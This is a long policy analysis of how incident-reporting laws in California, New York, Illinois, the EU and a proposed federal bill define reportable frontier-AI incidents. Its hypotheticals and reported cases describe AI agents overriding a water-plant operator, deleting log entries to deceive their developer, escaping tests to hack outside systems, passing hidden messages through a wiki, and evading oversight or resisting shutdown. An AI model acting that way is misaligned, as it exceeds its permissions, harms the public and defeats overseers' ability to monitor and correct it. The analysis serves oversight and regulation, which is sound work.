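The law also protects some employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues. Protection covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates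 to anyone who uses it.

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the protection mostly applies only after harm occurs. That appears to be a misreading, because neither ground in the California Legislature's text requires prior harm. Wiener's account, that employees can report "before or after", is closer to the text. The outlet's other criticism, that the late amendments excluded contractors and most employees, is better supported. The injury requirement also weakens this channel indirectly. If a developer doesn't report a theft of its model weights and nobody has been hurt, an employee can't call that a violation of the reporting duty. To be protected, she has to believe that the theft creates a danger of catastrophic scale.

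Members of the public, too, can report only critical safety incidents, and they must explain why the event qualifies. A technician at the water plant would struggle to do so after the night with the broken pump.

The law encourages voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold, but not about near misses involving frontier models. A developer that voluntarily reported such a near miss couldn't be sure that the exemption from the public-records law covered its report, which gives its lawyers a reason to advise against reporting it.

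The yearly Cal OES summary, due from January 1, 2027, goes to the Legislature and the governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Keeping it anonymous will be hard because the law covers so few companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five that it covered in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If one of them has a serious accident that makes the news, a description detailed enough to be useful will identify the company. Cal OES may respond by publishing little more than a count of incidents.

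### What the yearly review covers

By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider federal and international standards, the views of outside groups, and whether others can verify who is covered. The required review does not include the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk".

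The recommendations aren't binding. The July bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not the definition of an incident. The committee listed the removal of that power among the concessions to opponents. A new definition of "frontier model" would change which events are reportable, since each kind of incident involves such a model, but it wouldn't remove the injury requirement.

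Cal OES could also change the threshold for some developers by designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer could then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and would violate the California act if it failed to do so. If the federal standard covered near misses, developers that chose it would have to report them, but others could keep to California's narrower duty. The federal standard also needn't require any report to California, so Cal OES might receive less information even if the federal government received more.

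Otherwise, changing the definition takes an ordinary bill. At a press event on November 10, 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to add in August 2026 would help developers discover more events. Under the definition Newsom signed, though, if a model broke into another company's systems and copied its confidential files, the incident would be reportable only if there were also an injury, a catastrophic harm, or evidence that the model had deceived its own developer in the way the law describes.

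## Reporting evidence of increased risk: SB 1047, New York and Illinois

In 2024, a year before California adopted an injury requirement, its Legislature passed a bill without one, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but New York's legislators used much of its wording in the first version of the RAISE Act.

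### SB 1047's definition

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of these events:

- a model autonomously does something no user requested;
- someone steals, maliciously uses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorized access to the weights, or the weights "escape";
- technical or administrative controls fail critically, including those that limit who can modify the model;
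- someone uses the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

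If a rival's research shows that a certain kind of model is more dangerous than anyone thought, the list does not require a developer of such a model to report it, because no listed event has happened to the developer's own model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required a report about the engineer with the expired permission, but the risk phrase would not have.

The problem is the word "increases". Stolen weights do increase the risk, since one more party can now run the model. The in-house agent's saved password was also a new risk, but an engineer can change a password in a minute. As under SB 53's deception clause, the developer could have argued that deleting the log entry only revealed an existing risk. Officials would then have missed an event they could have learned a lot from.

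The phrase "by means of" was also ambiguous. Suppose burglars break into a data center but leave without the weights. If the phrase described how the risk increased, the developer wouldn't have to report the burglary, because nobody took or opened the weights. If it described how the eventual harm would happen, the burglary could be reportable, because it made a later harm through stolen weights more likely.

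SB 1047's main civil penalty came much closer to requiring harm than its reporting duty did. The penalty applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. A developer that failed to report a theft nobody had yet exploited might have faced only an injunction or a claim for damages, unless the Attorney General could show that the failure to report was itself an imminent threat.

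### New York's first version

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered any known case of critical harm. It also covered four kinds of event if they happened in a way that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These were nearly the same as the four in SB 1047, except that unauthorized use of a model could count whatever the user's purpose. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention to commit what would be a serious crime.

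Asking for evidence of increased risk largely solves the problem of the deleted log entry. The developer has to report what the deletion reveals, even if the tendency was there all along. But the act didn't give a baseline for measuring the increase. The most sensible one is probably what the developer believed before the event, as recorded in its latest risk assessment. A developer that had always expected the worst of its model would then have less to report than an optimistic one, which is an awkward result.

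No user had asked the agent to raise the chlorine dose on the night with the broken pump, so the event was of a listed kind. The developer would also have had to judge whether the agent's conduct counted as a crime and whether there was "meaningful human intervention". The conduct would probably count as a crime, since a person who raised the dose tenfold and then overrode the operator would be reckless at the very least. The question of human intervention is less clear, because the operator did intervene but the agent reversed the operator's action.

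The number of casualties is even harder to judge. Forty people in that town would have gone to hospital, well short of 100, but the same agent could run a city's plant. The act referred to the risk of critical harm in general, so the developer should probably have considered the city as well. On balance, the developer would have had to report, though a lawyer could have disputed two of these steps.

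The developer had 72 hours to report, starting when it learned of an incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. It therefore needed only a reasonable belief that there was evidence of increased risk. A cautious developer would have reported a lot under this rule, while one that trusted its model could have convinced itself that most reports were unnecessary.

Theft raised a further difficulty. If someone other than the developer, such as a thief, used a model to cause harm, the harm counted only if it passed the act's strict causal test. That test required, among other things, that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. It didn't apply to harm a model did by itself. A developer that reported a theft would therefore have come close to conceding that it could have prevented whatever the thief did next.

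The act also banned large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the Attorney General could have used a developer's own report of increased risk as evidence that it should not have deployed the model. Violations of the act, including failures to report, carried penalties of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. SB 1047 had a similar ban on deployment.

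Neither SB 1047 nor this version of the RAISE Act excluded evaluations from its definition of a safety incident. If testers ask a model to break into a mock power station and it does, it has only done what its users requested. But if testers find a way around the model's safeguards, that could be a critical failure of technical controls, and it is evidence of increased risk. Developers hire testers to find such failures, so a literal reading of the definition could have required dozens of reports after a good month of testing, a problem that a single clause on evaluations would have fixed.

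### The governor's changes

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that Governor Kathy Hochul has actively used chapter amendments as an alternative to vetoing bills.

Negotiations over the RAISE Act at first seemed deadlocked, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, but legislators thought it weakened the bill too much. Like California's law, the proposal gave developers 15 days to report and, on Route Fifty's account, required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. Legislative leaders got the 72-hour deadline and the reference to reasonable belief restored. Hochul signed the legislature's text on December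 19, 2025, after she and the legislators had agreed to rewrite it.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, rewrote the law on March 27, 2026. It repealed the whole article and replaced "safety incident" with "critical safety incident", which covers the same four kinds of incident as California's definition. It also moved the effective date from the ninetieth day after signature to January 1, 2027. The ninetieth day was March 19, so the broad definition appears to have been in force for about a week before the amendment.

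Hochul's stated reason was uniformity. In remarks quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, she said the law built on California's framework to create "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. This helps developers, whose staff have to learn only one definition. But New York could have spared them much of the work without narrowing its own definition, because a developer that monitored for a broader set of incidents would also find nearly all of California's.

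A shared definition should also make counts from different states comparable, but the counts may overlap. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so a single accident could be reportable in several states. Because each state will anonymize its yearly summary, anyone who adds the summaries together may count that accident more than once.

Berman and Oberfield also credit the governor with softening liability by letting developers argue that someone else was responsible, but the legislature's June version already allowed that argument in almost the same words.

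### When New York's 72 hours begin

Accounts of the signed deal differ on what starts New York's reporting period. Berman and Oberfield's article says the 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, while Route Fifty says reasonable belief is enough.

The amended statute contains both standards. A developer must report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. The better reading is that the 72 hours begin when the developer learns those facts. If a developer could choose to wait for its own determination, the reasonable belief standard would have very little effect, because the facts that support a reasonable belief almost always come first. Legislators had also bargained to get that standard into the law. Because the test is objective, the 72 hours can begin before anyone at the company has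 concluded that an incident occurred.

New York relaxed the standard of proof, but the developer must still have reason to believe that a critical safety incident *has occurred*. For three of the four kinds, that means harm has occurred. In the example of the contractor who copied a model's weights, the developer still has nothing to report under the weights clause until the patient dies. If the traces of the attack then look like the work of the stolen copy, the developer must report within 72 hours, even though it can't yet prove that the copy was its own.

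### What New York gave up and what it gained

| Element | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| Loss of control that causes one minor injury | Reportable only if it is evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Reportable |
| Who must report | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers |
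| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Covered only if trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who receives the report | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency division | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |

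The biggest loss in coverage is the theft of weights, followed by failed controls and misuse that haven't yet hurt anyone. Coverage of some events with victims also became less certain. In the earlier example, a man used a frontier model's help to make a nerve agent and killed ten people. If the developer's terms forbade that use, as they surely would, the June version would have covered it as unauthorized use that gave obvious evidence of increased risk. Under the amended act, whether it is covered depends on the same disputed reading of "materialization" as in California.

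The benefit is that developers must report some small harms without first predicting whether larger ones could follow. If a model escapes its developer's control in a warehouse and bruises a worker's hand, the developer must report it without considering whether the same failure could injure 100 people. Under the June version, the developer could have decided that the bruise was not evidence of that larger risk and left it unreported.

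New York also requires large developers to send the office quarterly summaries about models they use in-house, as California does. The office must agree to any other schedule, whereas California lets the developer choose one. Unlike California, New York also requires developers that follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's to send the office copies of their federal reports.

The amendment that dropped New York's risk threshold also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. The ban had given developers a strong reason to fear a broad definition of a safety incident, because a report of increased risk could show that they had broken the law merely by deploying the model. Without the ban, such a report might still show that a large developer had failed to follow its own published framework, but the legal exposure is much smaller. Developers would therefore have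 found the risk threshold easier to accept if New York had kept it.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), legislators modeled it on the bills in California and New York as part of a push for a state-led national framework.

The definition of a critical safety incident in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches New York's amended version word for word, including the injury requirements.

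Illinois differs mostly in when its reporting deadline starts and who receives reports, rather than in its definition. The 72 hours run only from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the argument about a "determination" can't arise. Developers report to the Attorney General as well as the state emergency agency, whereas in New York the office only has to consider passing a report on to the Attorney General. The Illinois arrangement is better for accountability, but it probably makes developers somewhat less candid.

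Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, but not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor will therefore check whether a developer follows its own procedure for identifying critical safety incidents, but the act doesn't require a check that the developer reported each one. The auditor can see unredacted information and must describe material deviations from the framework. If a near miss happened because the developer ignored its own safeguards, the audit could reveal it even though the incident definition doesn't cover it. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the public might learn of it too.

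Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the duty to publish a framework also doesn't begin until 2028. Throughout 2027, developers will have to report incidents to Illinois, but Illinois law won't require them to explain how they look for incidents.

Employees are another possible source of such evidence. Illinois protects those who disclose dangers, on much the same terms as California does, but New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

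### Widening the duty by rule in New York

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the new office and its power to issue rules among the law's advantages over California's. The office can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, because that is in the statute, but it may be able to require other reports.

The amended act lets the office adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency consistent with the act's purpose. The act gives an expressly non-exhaustive list of examples: providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

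A rule requiring developers to report thefts of model weights, even when nobody is hurt, would fit these words fairly well. It would create a new kind of report without changing the definition. New York's legislature also repeated California's finding that reports should keep authorities informed of emerging risks, which is hard to do with injury reports alone.

A developer that challenged the rule would still have decent arguments. "May consider" is weaker than "may adopt", and the examples mostly concern incidents that already qualify and documents that developers already have to write. The strongest argument is that an earlier definition covered such thefts, and the legislature repealed it in the same bill that created the rulemaking power. A court could well conclude that the office was restoring by rule what the legislature had removed. A narrow rule, such as one on thefts by outsiders,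 would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that effectively restored the old definition.

Interpreting the existing definition would be safer still. A rule could define "loss of control" and "materialization", and explain that a risk counts as increased when an event shows it to be greater than the developer had assessed. That would apply the best feature of the June version to the deception clause and be much easier to defend as implementing the statute.

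Any new kind of report would also need protection from public disclosure and a way to enforce it. The public-records exemption wouldn't clearly cover a near-miss report required by rule, just as it doesn't clearly cover voluntary near-miss reports in California. The office would have to find another exemption or persuade developers to accept that their reports could become public. The penalty for failing to report an incident might not apply either, so the Attorney General would probably have to rely on the separate penalty for failing to transmit a document required "under this article", and argue that this includes documents required by a rule made under the article.

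The rulemaking power takes effect with the rest of the new article on January 1, 2027, and the amendment has no clause letting the office adopt rules sooner. The office could publish a proposal before then, but developers will probably begin reporting under the statute's definition alone. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act, which can include changes to the definition of an incident. Illinois has the same arrangement from 2029.

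## Reporting serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident once and creates two separate duties to report one. Both duties fall on providers, roughly the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the EU market. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report to national authorities.

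### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms. The European Commission (2025) reproduces this definition in its draft guidance on Article 73.

The first is a death or serious harm to a person's health. This is a higher threshold than California's "bodily injury", so the worker's bruised hand would be enough in California but not in the EU.

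The second is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. Engineers nearly always restore the supply, so a developer could argue that even a week-long blackout doesn't count. The disruption at the water plant on the night with the broken pump almost certainly doesn't count, because a technician ended it after forty minutes.

The third is an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, which has no counterpart in the American statutes. Nobody has to be hurt or lose money. The Commission's draft guidance limits this category to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, though a literal reading of the law could cover one rejected job applicant. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists some of the guidance's examples, including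 credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions and biometric systems that frequently misidentify people from certain backgrounds.

The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum amount, so an autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone would easily qualify. In California, whether the developer would have to report the same attack depends on the disputed meaning of "materialization".

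The required causal link is also looser than in the American laws. If the utility had switched off its chlorine alarm before the forty people fell ill, the developer could hardly deny that its agent had at least indirectly led to the harm. But one of the four harms must have occurred. Several other terms are open to argument, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that they are undefined or vague.

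### The dropped near-miss wording

The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, covered near misses. It defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm, much as the EU's medical-device rules do. The phrase "might have led" would have covered the night with the broken pump.

The governments of the member states appear to have removed the phrase. The Council, which represents them, left it out of its negotiating position in December 2022, while the European Parliament kept it in its position in June 2023. The Act adopted in 2024 also omits it.

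The reason for deleting "might have led" and "might lead" is unclear. One plausible explanation is that "might lead" was too broad, since almost any fault in a hiring or credit system might lead to serious harm for somebody. The proposed duty also applied to the providers of a great many high-risk systems, rather than to a handful of frontier developers. That is a fair argument for deleting "might lead", but a weaker one for deleting "might have led", which requires a past event that someone can investigate. The 2021 proposal had no reporting duty for general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and it uses the narrower definition.

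### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Providers of these models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article gives no number of days for "undue delay".

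The duty has applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office gained its formal powers of investigation and enforcement on August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also impose it for incomplete information. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with California's $1 million.

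### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote its chapter on safety and security. Commitment 9 of that chapter sets a deadline for an initial report according to what happened. act legal lists them:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
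|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the disruption or the death. Developers have more time to report a death than a theft of weights. This is reasonable because officials may still be able to contain a theft or a failing power grid, but they can't reverse a death.

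The five-day category is the most important difference from the American laws because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). In the earlier example of the contractor who copied a model's weights, California requires no report until the theft leads to a patient's death. Under the Code, the developer would apparently have to report within five days of discovering the theft.

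A developer that has signed the Code should assume that it has to report the theft of a model's weights, although the Code can be read more narrowly. The Code exists to carry out Article 55, which covers only serious incidents, and a voluntary document can't widen a definition in a statute. On that reading, the five-day limit only speeds up the report when a breach has also caused one of the four harms. But copying a file rarely kills anyone or stops a power station within five days, so the mention of weights would have almost no effect. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

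The same category could even cover the broken pump incident. The agent logged in to a controller it had no permission to use, which is a cybersecurity breach, and a regulator might well call it serious. The in-house agent that saved a password and deleted the log entry is a harder case because it stayed on its developer's own systems. California's law has a clause about deceiving the developer that might apply, but the Code's list of deadlines has no equivalent.

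### What the reports contain

An initial report has seven items:

- the dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of its involvement;
- the developer's response;
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do.

If the developer doesn't know something yet, it records that it doesn't know. It then sends an updated report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

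The developer can leave two further items for these later reports. One is a root cause analysis, including the inputs that produced the model's behavior and any safeguards that failed. The other is any pattern the developer finds in its monitoring and can reasonably connect with the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses".

This gives near misses a narrow role, because the item only adds information to a report that the developer must already file for some other reason. If nobody fell ill after the night with the broken pump, the item would not apply. If forty people went to hospital a month later, the developer's follow-up report should mention that night, but the AI Office would learn of the warning only after people had been harmed.

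Still, the reports are much better suited to learning than the brief ones California requires, and the developer must keep its records for at least five years. But the company whose model failed writes the root cause analysis itself, and although the analysis may be candid, nobody outside the company has to check it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

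According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code also requires developers to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. The technician at the water plant could therefore send her account to the developer, which would decide whether to pass it on.

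The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). According to act legal, the Commission states that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That should make developers somewhat more willing to report, but it doesn't rule out the AI Office using the facts in a report to open an investigation.

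### Signatories and everyone else

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to incident reporting. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to report serious incidents, because the duty comes from the Act. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, since the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as adequate for that purpose. Other companies must show in their own way that they comply, which probably leads to more questions from the AI Office. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and a presumption of conformity. "Presumption" may be too strong,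 since the Act gives that status to formal European standards, not to codes.

The practical difference for reporting is largest when someone steals a model's weights. A developer outside the Code could argue that it isn't bound by the five-day deadline, and that a theft which has hurt nobody isn't a serious incident under Article 3(49). The AI Office could reply that the theft was itself serious harm to the developer's property, but that argument is weak if the developer still has its own copy.

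### High-risk systems

The Article 73 duty depends on a system's intended use rather than its model's capability. The provider must report an incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred as soon as the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the report no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

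An accident can fall under one duty and not the other. The Act's high-risk category for water supply covers systems intended as safety components. The water utility bought its agent to schedule maintenance, so the agent probably isn't a safety component, and Article 73 might not apply even though forty people went to hospital. Article 55 would apply if the agent ran on a model with systemic risk.

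Article 73 was due to take effect on August 2, 2026. On July 27, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty was presumably postponed too, since it applies only to providers of high-risk systems.

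The guidance is also still a draft. The Commission published it in September 2025, and companies had until November 7 to comment. Freshfields notes that the draft applies only to Article 73. The draft's explanations of the four harms are therefore at most persuasive, not binding, for a frontier developer, even though both duties use the same definition. National authorities may also interpret that definition differently, and *AI Act Incident Notification*, an academic article on the definition, questions whether a uniform interpretation across the member states is possible.

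### OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On July 23, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received "a notification" from OpenAI but declined to give details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organizations during tests, had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

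Neither Regnier nor these officials said whether OpenAI had given the notice because the law required it. The timing fits the Code. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so a notice by July 23 was within five days. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also treats the notice as a report to the AI Office and contrasts it with a later case in which OpenAI filed none. However, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, though those documents may not include the July notice. Most likely, OpenAI used the Act's reporting channel without anyone having settled whether it had to.

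Lawyers disagree about whether the breach had to be reported, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model had been released and was available in Europe.

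The case for a legal duty to report is fairly strong because the second model was already on sale, so testing it wasn't pre-market testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

If only the unreleased model had been involved, the developer would have had a much better defense. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) describes uncertainty about how that limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test. The limit seems meant for planned trials, not escapes. A Commission official nevertheless thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The American statutes avoid this problem because they don't make a developer's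 duty depend on whether it has released the model.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests it reads the duty narrowly. In September, outside researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but that OpenAI had sent no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI's account is right, it's hard to identify a serious harm that occurred.

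Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote on September 7 that Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI sent an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, so one of them has probably misread him. The Next Web observes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without any concrete consequence.

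The AI Office can also request information without waiting for a report. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that by mid-October the office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Officials can use this power to ask about a near miss that no provider has a duty to report, but they first have to hear of it from someone else.

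## Listing dangerous events and capabilities: federal proposals

A legislator can also set a reporting threshold by listing specific events and discoveries that must be reported, whatever their consequences. The fullest American example is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House in June 2026. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

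### What Moran's bill would make reportable

A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knows, or reasonably believes, that any of the following has occurred:

- behavior showing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, resist shutdown or gain access it isn't allowed;
- theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy them out;
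- capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to think the implications are serious;
- capabilities that could materially help people get chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they couldn't otherwise get;
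- a near miss involving any of these;
- anything else related to serious harm that Commerce adds by rule.

The broken pump incident is easy to classify under this list because the agent logged in to a controller without permission and then overrode the operator. The developer would have to report it without estimating how many people the water might have poisoned. The in-house agent's deletion of its log entry would also count. The developer would have had to report the contractor's copying of the weights in March within a week of discovering it, rather than after a patient died in November.

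But the clause on behavior has no minimum severity. A coding agent that tries to open a forbidden folder, is refused and moves on has arguably attempted to gain unauthorized access, and a popular agent might do that thousands of times a day. The bill directs Commerce to minimize undue burden, so Commerce's guidelines could probably exclude trivial attempts. Until Commerce wrote them, developers would have to guess which attempts to report.

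The evaluation exclusion is narrower than California's. Behavior is exempt only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model isn't in production use, and the behavior doesn't indicate that the model would act the same way in deployment. The last condition makes sense, since developers run these tests to predict how a model will behave in deployment. It also means that more realistic tests will more often produce reportable behavior.

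The near-miss clause adds less than one might expect. It applies when a listed event was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented only by luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The clause doesn't cover the broken pump, because the agent's conduct was itself a listed event. It would cover a case where police arrested the contractor for drunk driving on his way to copy the weights. If the developer's own alarm had stopped him, the clause wouldn't apply, although engineers would learn more from that case about which safeguards work.

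### Reporting a capability before any incident

The clauses on hacking, AI research and weapons apply even if nothing has gone wrong, so they cover what Wei and Heim call hazards. None of the three state laws would have required an incident report when tests first showed that the agent could break into chlorine controllers. Moran's bill would have required one if the ability was serious enough. Commerce could then have warned utilities while the agent was still on the developer's servers.

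The bill would also cover a developer that finds its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon, a case that California's legislators discussed but didn't clearly provide for. The developer would have to report what the model could do, even if no one had released the weapon.

The seven-day deadline is hard to apply because a capability doesn't emerge on a particular day. Suppose a model succeeds at two of ten practice break-ins in May, five in June after engineers give it better tools, and eight in August. The bill doesn't specify which result starts the seven days, or whether the developer must report again when the next version succeeds at nine. The cyber clause also covers capabilities that "could" help operations that "could" pose serious risks. Any good coding model can find some software flaws, so under this wording one developer might report every release while another might wait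 until a model takes over a power station in a test.

By contrast, the words "when unprompted" could make the clause on AI research too narrow, because developers normally automate research by telling a model to do it.

The law would also be somewhat circular. Commerce would choose which models it covers, giving particular weight to whether a model is capable of the listed activity. A model might therefore be covered because it is good at hacking, and its developer would then have to report that same ability. A useful report would describe a change, such as a sudden jump in ability between two versions.

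A regulation could fix much of this by naming a test and a score, provided Commerce kept the test up to date. The government could also look for dangerous capabilities itself. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials would then depend less on a developer's judgment of its own model.

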